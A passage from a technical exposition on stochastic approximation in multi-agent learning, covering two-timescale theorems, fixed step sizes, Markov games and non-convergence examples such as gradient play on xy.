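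*The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) extends the Borkar–Meyn theorem to data from a Markov chain. The extended theorem keeps the condition on the limiting ODE and requires H to be Lipschitz in x, with a constant that may depend on the data but has a finite average. The other main condition is that the sum of deviations from the long-run average, multiplied by the step size, tends to zero, both for H at each fixed x and for the Lipschitz constants. For step sizes 1/n, this is the law of large numbers. The parameters then stay bounded and converge to a bounded invariant set of the mean ODE.

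This proof does not use a solution of the Poisson equation. It shows that the rescaled path tracks the limiting ODE along a selected sequence of windows in which the parameters grow, which is enough to rule out unbounded growth. The theorem covers algorithms that learn about one policy from data generated by another while keeping a running trace of past states, which can be unbounded even with finitely many states and actions. For linear updates, only the average matrix needs eigenvalues with negative real parts, so individual updates can push the parameters outwards.

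### When other learners change the chain

The extension by Liu, Chen and Zhang assumes that the chain has a single long-run distribution that does not depend on x, so it covers a learner who collects data with a fixed policy, but not learners whose choices change as they learn. In a game, one learner's data also depend on the other learners' parameters. When x contains all the learners' parameters, the chain must also include every variable that affects the next state.

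Liu, Xie and Zhang give conditions for chains that depend on x and apply them to single-agent Q-learning. The chain must be able to reach every state from every other, without a fixed period, for every x and in the limit of any sequence of parameters. The effect of its starting state then fades at no less than some minimum rate that is the same for all x. The transition probabilities and the averaged update must also be Lipschitz in x, and if the parameters are not known to be bounded, the transition probabilities must become less sensitive to x as x grows. The proof compares the chain with a copy whose parameters were frozen a short time earlier. Other analyses let the policy change much more slowly than the value estimates.

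With several learners, the common rate of forgetting is probably the hardest condition to check usefully. Exploration by every learner can guarantee such a rate, but it may be tiny. Suppose ten learners each choose between two actions, with a minimum probability of 5% for each action, and the environment leaves some state only if all ten choose one particular action. The guaranteed probability of leaving is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion per round. Low softmax temperatures also make the transition probabilities very sensitive to the values, and if a learner always takes the action with the highest estimated value, these probabilities change abruptly at ties.

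Players who react to one another can create long memory even in a game with no other state. Suppose two players each copy the other's last action, except that with probability ε they do the opposite. If ε = 0, they repeat one action together forever or keep swapping actions, depending on how they start, so there is no unique long-run distribution. For any ε strictly between 0 and 1, the long-run distribution is unique. Let g be the number of players choosing the first action, minus 1. Its expected next value is (1 − 2ε)g, so the solution of the Poisson equation is g/(2ε). This is 50g at ε = 0.01 and 500g at ε = 0.001. The derivative of the solution with respect to ε grows even faster. Its size per unit of g is 1/(2ε²), which rises from 5,000 to 500,000 between the same two values of ε. If the players gradually stop exploring, so that ε falls towards 0, no single Lipschitz constant holds for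 the whole run, even though the chain has a unique long-run distribution at every finite time.

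## Learners that update at different speeds

Learners in the same system often use different step sizes. A player may update its payoff estimates quickly and its strategy slowly, or one player may learn faster than another. If the ratio between the step sizes stays fixed, the tracking theorem still applies, with parts of the averaged update multiplied by constants. If one step size becomes negligible relative to the other, the system is a two-timescale scheme, and two smaller ODEs replace the mean ODE.

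### Borkar's two-timescale theorem

Let x be the fast variable and y the slow one:

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n) × ( h(x(n), y(n)) + M(n+1) )

y(n+1) = y(n) + b(n) × ( g(x(n), y(n)) + M′(n+1) ), with b(n)/a(n) → 0.

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed this scheme. Suppose that h and g are Lipschitz, that both variables stay bounded, and that the noise and both step-size sequences meet the usual conditions. The theorem makes three further demands:

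- For every fixed y, the fast ODE dx/dt = h(x, y) has a unique equilibrium λ(y), which is stable and attracts every solution.
- The function λ is Lipschitz.
- The reduced ODE dy/dt = g(λ(y), y) has a unique equilibrium y*, which is stable and attracts every solution.

Then, with probability one, y(n) tends to y* and x(n) tends to λ(y*). The third condition is needed only for this convergence. Leslie and Collins (2002) state in *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* that without it, the gap between x(n) and λ(y(n)) still goes to zero, and y is an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of the reduced ODE. The limit set theorem then applies to y.

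The proof looks at the same run on two clocks, as Leslie (2025), in *Multiple-timescales learning in games*, sets out step by step. On the fast clock, each update lasts a(n), and the slow update becomes

y(n+1) = y(n) + a(n) × (b(n)/a(n)) × ( g(x(n), y(n)) + M′(n+1) ).

The factor b(n)/a(n) goes to zero, so the pair (x, y) tracks the ODE dx/dt = h(x, y), dy/dt = 0. Every solution of this ODE tends to a point (λ(y), y), so x(n) approaches λ(y(n)).

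On the slow timescale, update n takes time b(n). Replacing x(n) with λ(y(n)) changes g by at most its Lipschitz constant times the distance between x(n) and λ(y(n)). This change is a bias that tends to zero, so y tracks the reduced ODE.

If the fast ODE had several stable equilibria for some y, the velocity of y would depend on which one x had reached. The reduced ODE might not have unique solutions if λ were discontinuous.

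### A linear example

Take h(x, y) = −x − 2y and g(x, y) = 2x + 3y, with fast steps n^(−0.6) and slow steps n^(−1). For fixed y, x tends to λ(y) = −2y. Substituting this into g gives the reduced ODE

dy/dt = −4y + 3y = −y.

All three conditions hold, and both variables tend to zero if they stay bounded. With equal step sizes, both eigenvalues of the mean ODE are 1, so its nonzero solutions grow without bound. The conditions would fail if y were the fast variable, because its ODE for fixed x, dy/dt = 2x + 3y, has no stable equilibrium.

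For linear systems dx/dt = Ax + By, dy/dt = Cx + Dy with x fast, Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, gives the standard test, which requires all eigenvalues of A and of D − CA⁻¹B to have negative real parts. Here A is −1 and D − CA⁻¹B is 3 − 4 = −1. Vidyasagar also proves boundedness instead of assuming it, for nonlinear systems with suitable Lyapunov functions. If the noise has zero conditional mean and bounded variance, the squared error falls faster than n^(−η) for every η below 1. The best earlier rate for the unaveraged scheme was n^(−2/3).

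The theorem describes the limit, and early updates can behave very differently. The ratio of the two step sizes is n^0.4. With a fixed ratio r, the system would be stable only for r above 3, and the actual ratio first exceeds 3 at n = 16. Starting from x = y = 1 without noise, y grows to about 37 by n = 9 before it starts to fall. The size of x still exceeds its target of 2|y| by about 10% after 1,000 updates, and by 0.4% after a million. A unit of slow time that begins at update 1,000 contains about 19 units of fast time, and one that begins at update one million contains about 309.

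### Fast estimates and slow strategies

Leslie and Collins apply the theorem to players who see only their own payoffs. Like the softmax learners of the last section, these players keep a value for every action. But they update these values with the larger step size and use the smaller one to move their strategies towards the logit response. If strategies are held fixed and every action has positive probability, each value converges to the expected payoff of its action. The reduced ODE is then the mean ODE of stochastic fictitious play.

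Players who know neither the game nor their opponents' actions therefore get the same convergence results as players who know both. Leslie and Collins prove convergence with probability one in two-player zero-sum games and in partnership games, where all players receive the same payoff. The limits are logit equilibria, where each player's strategy is a logit response to the other players' strategies.

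The method also fails in games where stochastic fictitious play fails. In Shapley's game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, and in a three-player version of matching pennies, the only equilibrium is unstable at low temperatures, and nearby solutions approach a cycle. Pemantle's theorem on unstable points does not rule out convergence to the equilibrium here, because the sampling noise enters through the values and its effect on the slowly updated strategies vanishes. Leslie and Collins can therefore conclude only that the probability of reaching the equilibrium is below one.

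The same separation helps in stochastic games, where the players' actions also determine which state they face next. If the estimated values of future states change slowly, the players face a nearly fixed game in each state. Leslie describes how this leads to convergence in two-player zero-sum stochastic games.

### Players with ordered speeds

Leslie and Collins then give each player a different speed. In three-player matching pennies, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each player receives 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. Suppose each player knows the current expected payoffs and shifts its probability of heads towards the logit response. At τ = 0.1 and equal speeds, the equilibrium where everyone mixes evenly has eigenvalues −6 and 1.5 ± 4.3i, so it is unstable.

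Now let player 3 be the fastest and player 1 the slowest. If player 1 favours heads, player 3 settles on mostly tails, and player 2 follows player 3. Player 1 then responds with tails, so its probability of heads falls. If player 1 favours tails, that probability rises by the same argument. The reduced ODE has a single variable, and its eigenvalue at the equilibrium is −1 − 5³ = −126. Leslie and Collins prove convergence in this cyclic game for any number of players and any order of speeds, and also in Shapley's game.

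With two players, the reduced ODE for the slow player's strategy π is

dπ/dt = β₁(β₂(π)) − π,

where β₁ and β₂ are the logit responses of the slow and the fast player. If the slow player has only two actions, this equation has one variable and every solution converges. There is no general proof for larger games, but Leslie reported in 2025 that he had yet to find a game in which the equation fails to converge.

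Changing the speeds affects the stability of these equilibria but not their location. The slow player responds to the opponent's current strategy without anticipating the opponent's reaction.

**Several fast equilibria.** Suppose three players each receive 1 if they all choose the same action and 0 otherwise. When τ = 0.1 and the slowest player mixes evenly, the other two have three equilibria, in which both choose the first action about 1%, 50% or 99% of the time. λ(y) is then not unique, so the theorem does not apply. The earlier result for partnership games guarantees convergence if all strategies move at the same speed, so ordering the speeds loses a guarantee in this game.

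An exact best response usually violates the Lipschitz condition because it jumps where a player is indifferent, as at the equilibrium of two-player matching pennies. The logit response with temperature τ has a slope of magnitude 1/τ there, which is 10 at τ = 0.1 and 100 at τ = 0.01. The theorem covers the logit response at every positive temperature, but the exact best response requires a differential inclusion.

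Independent players may not be able to coordinate their step sizes. Leslie and Collins suggest that each player use step size n^(−ρ) in round n, with ρ drawn at random from a continuous distribution between 0.5 and 1. Two players then have different exponents with probability one, but the exponents can be close. If they are 0.80 and 0.81, one step size is only 15% larger than the other after a million rounds, and the ratio reaches ten only after 10^100 rounds. If the distribution is uniform, two exponents differ by less than 0.1 with probability 36%, and the ratio then takes more than ten billion rounds to reach ten.

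Speeds take longer to separate when there are more of them. In three-player matching pennies at τ = 0.1, the equilibrium becomes stable only when each player is about 10.1 times as fast as the next slower one. With step sizes n^(−1), n^(−0.8) and n^(−0.6), reaching that ratio takes about 106,000 rounds. If K players have exponents spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, reaching a tenfold ratio between neighbours takes 10^(2(K−1)) rounds, or 10^18 for ten players. With bounded noise, Benaïm's weaker step-size condition would allow exponents close to zero, but ten players would still need about a billion rounds.

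*Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives conditions for boundedness and convergence with any number of speeds. Three or more speeds arise, for example, when a reinforcement learner must also satisfy constraints. Leslie calls the rate of convergence "the elephant in the two-timescales room", and these conditions do not make convergence faster.

Constant step sizes with a large fixed ratio avoid the wait but leave a permanent error. Yang proves in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* that, for linear updates, the bias in both variables is roughly proportional to the two step sizes. The variance of each variable is at most proportional to its own step size.

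### Stable points that are not Nash equilibria

The linear example also describes a zero-sum game in which one player chooses x to minimise

f(x, y) = x²/2 + 2xy + 3y²/2

and the other chooses y to maximise it, both by following their gradients. The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, because f(0, y) = 3y²/2 and the maximiser gains from any move. Yet if the minimiser is fast enough, both players converge to the origin. The minimiser answers every y with x = −2y, and f(−2y, y) = −y²/2, which is largest at y = 0. The slow player's move would pay only if the opponent left x unchanged.

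A local Nash equilibrium is a point from which neither player can gain by making a small move alone. *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry, 2019) shows that several gradient methods for zero-sum games, including one with two timescales, can converge to points that are not local Nash equilibria. The paper also introduces a method called local symplectic surgery, whose only attracting equilibria are local Nash equilibria if the game is smooth enough and has no degenerate equilibria.

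The method separates the derivative matrix of the gradient dynamics into two parts. The symmetric part contains the curvature of f in each player's own variable, and the antisymmetric part contains the interaction between the players. The interaction can stabilise a point that is bad for one of them. A correction term cancels it at every equilibrium, which in the example leaves

dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = 3y

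near the origin, so y moves away. Computing the correction exactly would require solving a system of linear equations at every step. A fast auxiliary variable approximates the solution while the strategies move slowly.

This use of two speeds requires more coordination than ordered speeds do. Both players must adopt the method, and it uses second derivatives of f, including those that link their variables. The result does not rule out cycles away from the equilibria.

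### Competitive and cooperative solutions

Relative speeds can also determine which problem an algorithm solves. In *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021) consider a very large population of identical agents whose costs depend on the distribution of everyone's states. The competitive solution is a Nash equilibrium, while the cooperative solution is the policy that minimises each agent's cost when all agents follow it.

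Suppose that drivers choose between two roads. The travel time on the first equals the fraction of drivers who take it, and the travel time on the second is always 1. In the competitive solution, everyone takes the first road and has a travel time of 1. In the cooperative solution, half the drivers take each road and the average travel time is 3/4.

The algorithm of Angiuli and colleagues follows a single agent, which keeps a Q-table and estimates the population's distribution from its own states. If the estimate changes more slowly than the Q-table, the Q-table adjusts to an almost fixed population, as it would for an individual too small to affect the others. The estimate then drifts towards the distribution that the learned policy produces, and a rest point is a competitive solution. If the estimate changes faster than the Q-table, it tracks every change in the policy, as if all agents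 had made the same change. The Q-table then reflects the policy's effect on the population, which leads to the cooperative solution.

This result concerns one agent that uses its own experience to represent everyone else, so it does not imply that a real population of independent learners would start to cooperate if its members changed their learning rates.

### Boundedness with Markovian data

If the data come from a Markov chain, a two-timescale proof must account for the dependence between successive samples and address whether both variables stay bounded. Karmakar and Bhatnagar (2015), in *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise*, allow the learner's parameters to influence the chain and allow the chain to have several long-run distributions. They assume that the chain's states lie in a compact set and that the parameters stay bounded.

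Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove boundedness and convergence together in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*. The Markov chain can have an unbounded state space, but it needs a unique long-run distribution, and certain long-run averages must converge. The fast and reduced ODEs must have unique equilibria that attract every solution, and so must their limits for large parameters, as in the Borkar–Meyn theorem.

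The main difficulty is that x can remain large for a while after y has shrunk, so the current size of y need not bound the current size of x. Mahadevan and colleagues compare x with the largest earlier value of y instead. For some constant K that depends on the run,

|x(n)| ≤ K × ( 1 + max |y(i)| over i ≤ n ).

The proof then rescales the iterates by their largest values so far and shows that the limiting reduced ODE keeps y bounded. The inequality implies that x stays bounded too.

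Mahadevan and colleagues also identify an error in a 2025 convergence proof by Chandak and others, who infer that a run is bounded because its mean square is bounded. A counterexample is the sequence in which x(n) equals √n with probability 1/n and zero otherwise, independently for each n. The mean square is always 1, but the probabilities 1/n sum to infinity, so x(n) keeps taking arbitrarily large values.

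The 2026 theorem gives the first proof that a method called TDC with eligibility traces converges when it estimates the value of one fixed policy from data generated by another fixed policy. Mahadevan and colleagues leave actor-critic methods, in which the policy changes, to future work. The same difficulty would arise with several players who change their policies.

### Components with their own clocks

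Learners can also differ in how often they update. A Q-learner changes only the entry for the state and action that have just occurred, and players in a large system may act at different times. Borkar (1998), in *Asynchronous stochastic approximations*, shows that such a process follows an ODE of the form

dx/dt = D(t) h(x),

where D(t) is a diagonal matrix whose entries are the relative speeds of the components. These speeds depend on update frequencies and on how each component chooses its step size. A global clock uses the total number of rounds n, and a local clock uses the number of updates that the component itself has received.

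Suppose that one component updates in a random 1% of rounds and another in every round.

| Step size | Speed of the rarely updated component relative to the other |
|---|---|
| n^(−α), global clock | 0.01 |
| k^(−0.6) at its own k-th update | 0.16 |
| 1/k at its own k-th update | 1 |

With local steps of 1/k, the component's steps are 100 times as large but come one hundredth as often, so the two effects cancel.

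Borkar requires each component's share of the rounds to stay above some positive constant in the long run. Suppose a component updates only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With steps of 1/n on a global clock, its step sizes add up to 2, so it can freeze before it reaches an equilibrium. On a local clock it keeps moving, but after a billion rounds it has made only 30 updates and its step sizes add up to 4.0, compared with 21.3 for a component that updates every round. Players who explore less and less can violate the requirement, because they may play some actions too rarely.

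For a single tabular Q-learner with discounting, different positive speeds do not prevent convergence, because each entry still moves towards a target that reduces the largest error. In a game, different speeds can change the outcome. In the zero-sum example, the origin attracts the players only if the minimiser, x, moves more than three times as fast as the maximiser, y. If step sizes follow a global clock and the minimiser updates every round, this condition holds when the maximiser updates in fewer than a third of the rounds. If each player instead uses step size 1/k at their own k-th update, their speeds are equal and the origin is unstable, however rarely the maximiser updates.

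## Fixed learning rates and finite training runs

Most of the theorems so far assume step sizes that shrink to zero, but training runs usually keep the step size fixed for long stretches or stop after a set number of updates. With a fixed step size of a = 0.01, a million updates cover 10,000 units of ODE time, compared with 14.4 for step sizes of 1/n.

The price is noise that never dies out. If the running average uses a fixed step,

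x(n+1) = x(n) + a × ( Y(n+1) − x(n) ),

its variance v settles where v = (1 − a)²v + a²σ², which gives v = aσ²/(2 − a). At a = 0.01 the standard deviation stays at 0.07σ forever. An ordinary average is that accurate after 199 draws and keeps improving.

### Convergence over a fixed span of time

With shrinking steps, a single run comes ever closer to the ODE. With fixed steps, one compares different runs, each with a smaller step than the last. Let X be the interpolated path that starts at x. Benaïm (1998), in *Recursive algorithms, urn processes and chaining number of chain recurrent sets*, derives the standard result that for every T and every δ > 0,

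P( |X(t) − Φ(t, x)| ≥ δ for some t ≤ T ) → 0 as a → 0,

uniformly over starting points in any compact set. The noise may come from a finite Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on x, provided that the chain has a single recurrent class for every x.

This is convergence in probability rather than almost sure convergence. With a fixed step, the chance of a large deviation does not fall from one time window to the next, so large deviations can keep happening indefinitely. Hanif, Tembine and colleagues (2012) prove both kinds of result for the same multi-player rule in *On the Convergence of a Nash Seeking Algorithm*, and describe the choice as a trade-off. A fixed step reaches a given ODE time in fewer updates but gives the weaker form of convergence.

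The span T has to stay fixed while a shrinks. In matching pennies with payoff gradients, each player's probability of heads moves up or down by exactly 2a in every round. The average movement is perpendicular to the line from the centre, so the squared distance from the Nash equilibrium grows by 8a² per round on average. Players who start at the equilibrium therefore reach distance 0.5, the edge of the square, after about 0.25/(8a²) = 1/(32a²) rounds, which is later for smaller a but still finite. With a = 0.001, this takes about 31,000 rounds, or 31 units of ODE time, while the ODE solution stays at the centre.

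Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, find a similar drift for multiplicative weights and related rules. They model persistent noise in continuous time, so their theorems do not directly cover a fixed-step recursion. In zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the noisy strategies leave any compact set of fully mixed strategies in finite time, and their expected time to return is infinite. The process can converge only to pure Nash equilibria, so it cannot converge in matching pennies, which has none.

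### The long run at a fixed step

If the random inputs are independent, a fixed-step process is a Markov chain. A distribution is stationary for this chain if x(n+1) has that distribution whenever x(n) does. Benaïm shows that as the step tends to zero, every limit of the stationary distributions is an invariant measure of the flow, provided their mass does not escape to infinity.

In the proof, the process starts from its stationary distribution, so it has the same distribution at time T. For small a, the process approximately follows the flow up to time T from nearly every starting point, so the flow must also leave the limiting distribution unchanged.

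Unstable equilibria have invariant measures too, so ruling them out takes a further argument. Benaïm does this for several classes of flow when the noise acts in every direction. For example, if every attractor is an equilibrium or a periodic orbit, the limiting distribution lies on the stable ones. *Stochastic approximation algorithms with constant step size whose average is cooperative* (Benaïm and Hirsch, 1999) treats systems in which an increase in one variable never pushes another down, and applies its theorem to coordination games with two actions per player. Under the theorem's conditions, the process spends nearly all its time near stable equilibria, even if some solutions of the ODE are chaotic.

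### Rare transitions and the order of the limits

The process can move from one stable equilibrium to another. One of Benaïm's examples is an urn with a fixed number K of balls. Each step replaces a random ball with a new one, so the step size is 1/K. Suppose the new ball is red with probability 1/(1 + e^(4−8x)), where x is the fraction of red balls. This is the logit rule from the earlier matching game with τ = 0.25, and the ODE again has stable equilibria near 0.02 and 0.98 and an unstable one at 0.5.

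The number of red balls changes by at most one per update, so we can calculate the average time the urn takes to go from one stable equilibrium to the other. For large K, this time is about 24K × e^(0.327K).

| Balls | Step size | Average number of updates to cross |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 350,000 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 15 billion |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4 × 10^17 |

Suppose the urn starts with 60% red balls. By time 10 the ODE solution has practically reached 0.98. If K grows while the time stays at 10, the probability of a red majority tends to 1. If time grows while K stays fixed, the urn forgets its starting point, and by symmetry the probability tends to about 1/2, however large K is. "Step to zero" followed by "time to infinity" therefore gives 1, and the reverse order gives 1/2. For 100 balls the first answer is the useful one, because nobody will wait for the second. With 20 balls, a run of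 a few million updates would cross several times. (The limits of large populations and long times have a similar problem.)

Large-deviation theory, which estimates the probabilities of rare events, gives the exponent in more general systems. *A weak convergence approach to large deviations for stochastic approximations* (2025) traces the fixed-step theory to Freidlin and the first results for decreasing steps to Kushner. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each direction, the cost of a path is

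(1/2σ²) ∫ |dx/dt − h(x)|² dt,

which is zero if the path follows the ODE. A transition whose cheapest path costs B has a probability of roughly e^(−B/a). In a game, h is the joint averaged update of all the players, and finding the cheapest path is usually a hard problem in its own right.

For a single loss f, the time to climb from a minimum to a pass Δf higher grows roughly as exp(2Δf/(aσ²)), where a is the step size. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average number of updates needed to reach the global minimum is, to leading order, exponential in 1/a, so halving the step size roughly squares the waiting time. In the paper's example with three minima, the runs start near the middle one. Only some fall into the minimum on the side away from the global one, but the climb out of it is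 the hardest and dominates the average. Over 500 runs at each step size, the predicted slope fitted the logarithm of the waiting time with an R² of 0.97.

The long-run odds of SGD being near one minimum rather than another are just as sensitive to the step size a. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) show in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* that, with Gaussian noise of variance σ², a minimum whose loss is higher by d is about e^(−2d/(aσ²)) times as likely as the lower one. For d = 0.01 and σ = 1, this ratio is 0.14 at a = 0.01 and two in a billion at a = 0.001. If the noise varies across parameter space, the most likely minimum need not be the one with the lowest loss.

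A process can also appear to end up in different places depending on whether its steps are fixed or shrinking. In a planar example of Benaïm's, two orbits leave an unstable equilibrium B and return to it, forming a figure eight that attracts nearby solutions. With fixed steps, the stationary distribution concentrates on B as the step size tends to zero, whereas with shrinking steps the limit set is the whole figure eight or one of its loops. Benaïm calls these behaviours quite different, but the stationary distribution measures how much time the process spends in each region. By the earlier result on occupation measures, the process with shrinking steps also spends almost all its clock time near B.

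### Kerzreho's theorem for Markov games

*Homogenization of Multi-Agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-State Markov Games* (Kerzreho, 2025) derives an ODE for several reinforcement learners in a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. The motivation is algorithmic pricing, where researchers want to know whether learning programs come to collude. According to Kerzreho, earlier analytical work on this question covered only games without states.

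Let X(n) contain the parameters of all the learners, and let G(n) record the current state, the joint action and the next state. The theorem divides every update by a factor N and fits N times as many updates into each unit of time:

X(n+1) = X(n) + (1/N) × f(X(n), G(n)).

N is a scaling factor here, and the number of players stays fixed. As N grows, the parameters barely move while the game passes through many states. Suppose that under the current policies the game spends 80% of its time in a state where the average update is +1, and the rest in a state where it is −2. The parameters then move at speed 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. These percentages change as the policies change, so the general ODE is

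dy/dt = Σ μ_y(g) f(y, g),

where the sum runs over all values g of G, and μ_y is the long-run distribution of G with the parameters held at y. Kerzreho proves that X after Nt updates converges in distribution to the solution y(t). There are three assumptions:

- The parameters stay in a compact set, and f is Lipschitz in them.
- The policies are Lipschitz in the parameters.
- The game mixes uniformly: after some number of rounds k, it reaches each value g with probability at least c × q(g), whatever its starting point. The same k, c > 0 and distribution q must work for all parameters and all N.

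A Q-table meets the first condition if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, and a softmax policy meets the second. To meet the third, Kerzreho adds uniform exploration, but verifying the condition also requires the smallest transition probability in the game to be positive. Exploration alone cannot make a game mix if the first move leads permanently into one of two separate parts.

The proof cuts each unit of time into about N^(3/5) blocks of N^(2/5) updates. Within each block, it compares the game with a copy that uses the same random numbers but keeps the parameters frozen. A longer block brings the averages in the copy closer to their long-run values, but it also gives the real parameters more time to drift. These errors balance at N^(−1/5), so the expected distance from the ODE at any time up to T is at most N^(−1/5) times a constant that includes the factor exp(LT). Making the bound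 ten times smaller takes 100,000 times as many updates. The true error is probably much smaller. Under the same assumptions, using the Poisson equation should give a bound of order N^(−1/2), because the martingale part of the noise is of that order and the remaining terms are of order 1/N.

Because Kerzreho does not assume that the ODE has an attractor, the theorem applies to learners that cycle or never settle, but only over finite horizons. Kerzreho expects the ODE to remain accurate for longer if it has attractors, such as equilibria or limit cycles. Even then, a process with fixed N can eventually cross to another attractor, as the urn does, and on a limit cycle it can gradually drift ahead of or behind the ODE solution. Computing the ODE also requires the long-run distribution of the game at each point along the solution, which takes a lot of computation if there are many states.

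### A deep multi-agent training run

Suppose several agents train neural networks for a million updates with a step size of 0.0001. Each agent uses the Adam optimiser and learns from random samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer.

The run covers 100 units of ODE time, or 50 if the step falls linearly to zero. Such a schedule only changes how much ODE time each step covers, so the finite-time theorem still applies as the largest step tends to zero. But over 100 units the factor exp(LT) makes the worst-case bound too large to be useful, so a realistic guarantee needs some contraction towards an attractor. Kerzreho also assumes that the weights stay in a compact set, which may not hold for networks.

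The adaptive optimiser Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent root-mean-square size. In a game, this changes the players' relative speeds. In the zero-sum example of the last section, the origin is unstable at equal speeds but attracts both players if the minimiser moves more than three times as fast as the maximiser. If the maximiser's gradients are four times as noisy as the minimiser's, Adam slows the maximiser by about a factor of four near the origin, which makes the origin stable. An ODE built from the raw gradients would wrongly predict that it is unstable. *Stochastic optimization with momentum* proves theorems that cover Adam for one learner with a single loss and shrinking steps. Comparable results for several interacting learners seem to be missing.

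Some theorems cover training that passes repeatedly through a fixed dataset in random order. The noise then does not have zero mean given the past, because the examples already used determine which ones remain. *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal, 2026) studies games in which the averaged update pulls the players towards a solution at least in proportion to their distance from it. With a fixed learning rate a, the mean squared error settles at order a when examples are drawn independently and at order a² when the data are reshuffled.

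The average position can also differ from the solution, because noise shifts the mean when h is curved. *Bridging the Gap* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2017) analyses this bias for a single loss, and *Stochastic Methods in Variational Inequalities* (Vlatakis Gkaragkounis, 2023) analyses it for min-max problems. If the bias is proportional to the step size a, subtracting the result of a run with step 2a from twice the result of a run with step a cancels it. Emmanouilidis and colleagues combine this with reshuffling and a little added Gaussian noise to reduce the bias to order a³. Their condition excludes matching pennies, where the averaged update never points towards the equilibrium.

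A replay buffer is harder to analyse because it contains responses to policies that the other agents have since changed. Suppose both players in matching pennies learn from random draws out of the last 200 rounds, with learning rate a = 0.0001. The average draw is 100 rounds old, or 0.01 units of ODE time. To first order, an average delay of d turns the circles around the equilibrium into spirals that grow outward at rate 16d. With d = 0.01, the distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 4.3 units of ODE time, or 43,000 rounds.

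For a buffer of fixed size, this delay vanishes as the step tends to zero. One could then treat the buffer as part of the game's state, and Kerzreho's argument should still work if the enlarged game mixes. But at this step size, a buffer that holds the last million rounds has an average delay of 50 units, half the length of the whole run. An equation for such a system would have to include the players' past strategies as well as their current ones.

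## Why several learners need not reach equilibrium

The tracking theorems show that learners follow their mean ODE, but not where the ODE leads. One might hope to prove that it leads to a Nash equilibrium with an argument like this:

- The joint updates track the mean ODE.
- The updates stay bounded.
- Every internally chain transitive set of the ODE consists of Nash equilibria.
- So, by the limit set theorem, the learners approach the set of Nash equilibria.

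The argument is valid, and many learning rules meet the conditions for tracking and boundedness. But in most games, the ODE may have chain transitive sets other than equilibria, such as the circles in matching pennies. A convergence proof has to rule these out using some special property of the game or the learning rule.

### One learner's view and the joint view

Each learner's environment includes the other learners. If player 2 in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.6, player 1 gains 0.4 on average by showing heads instead of tails. If player 2 then moves to 0.4, the same choice loses player 1 0.4 on average. Player 1 has no fixed function to maximize, so convergence proofs for a single learner do not apply. The pair still follows one recursion with a fixed averaged update, because player 2's probability is one of the recursion's variables. But the joint ODE need not steadily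 increase any function either.

A proof can go wrong by mixing these two views. In *Convergence of Multiagent Learning Systems for Traffic control*, each junction in a road network is a Q-learner that chooses the length of a green phase, such as 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Its cost is the average congestion at its own and neighbouring junctions. The paper concludes that all the Q-tables converge because the joint update is a contraction. To establish the contraction, the proof compares the update's targets for two different sets of tables. The expected costs cancel in this comparison, leaving only the discounted future values.

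The costs cancel only if they are the same for both sets of tables. But the neighbours choose their green phases from their own tables, so different tables can lead to different phases and therefore different costs. If the junctions usually take the action that looks best, a tiny change in a neighbour's table can switch its green phase from 10 to 30 seconds. The argument works for one junction whose neighbours keep fixed timings, but it does not establish convergence when every junction learns.

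### Gradient play on xy

Suppose one player chooses x to minimise the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximise it. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players follow their own gradients, the mean ODE is

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x.

The squared radius x² + y² stays constant, so every solution circles the origin forever, except the equilibrium itself. The same system describes matching pennies if we ignore the boundary of the square of mixed strategies.

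A discrete step of size a replaces x with x − ay and y with y + ax. The new squared radius is

(x − ay)² + (y + ax)² = (1 + a²)(x² + y²).

With steps of 1/n, update n multiplies the squared radius by 1 + 1/n². The product of these factors converges to about 3.68, so the radius settles at 1.92 times its starting value. The rotation never stops, because the angle advances by about 1/n per step and these advances sum to infinity. But it slows down, as each lap multiplies the total number of updates by about 535. With a fixed step of 0.1, the squared radius grows by 1% per step, so the radius grows 145-fold in 1,000 steps.

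Other algorithms do better on this game. *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) compares gradient play with the extra-gradient method, which takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. On xy, each extra-gradient step multiplies the squared radius by 1 − a² + a⁴. The table gives the final radius as a multiple of the starting radius for runs without noise.

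| Method | Steps of 1/n, in the limit | 1,000 steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | 1.92 | 145 |
| Extra-gradient | 0.74 | 0.007 |

The extra-gradient method spirals into the equilibrium when the step size is fixed. With steps of 1/n it doesn't reach the equilibrium, because a step of size a moves it inward by an amount of order a², and the squared steps have a finite sum. It ends up circling the equilibrium as gradient play does, but at a smaller radius. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that randomness in the gradients can also remove the method's advantage.

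### Attractors that are not equilibria

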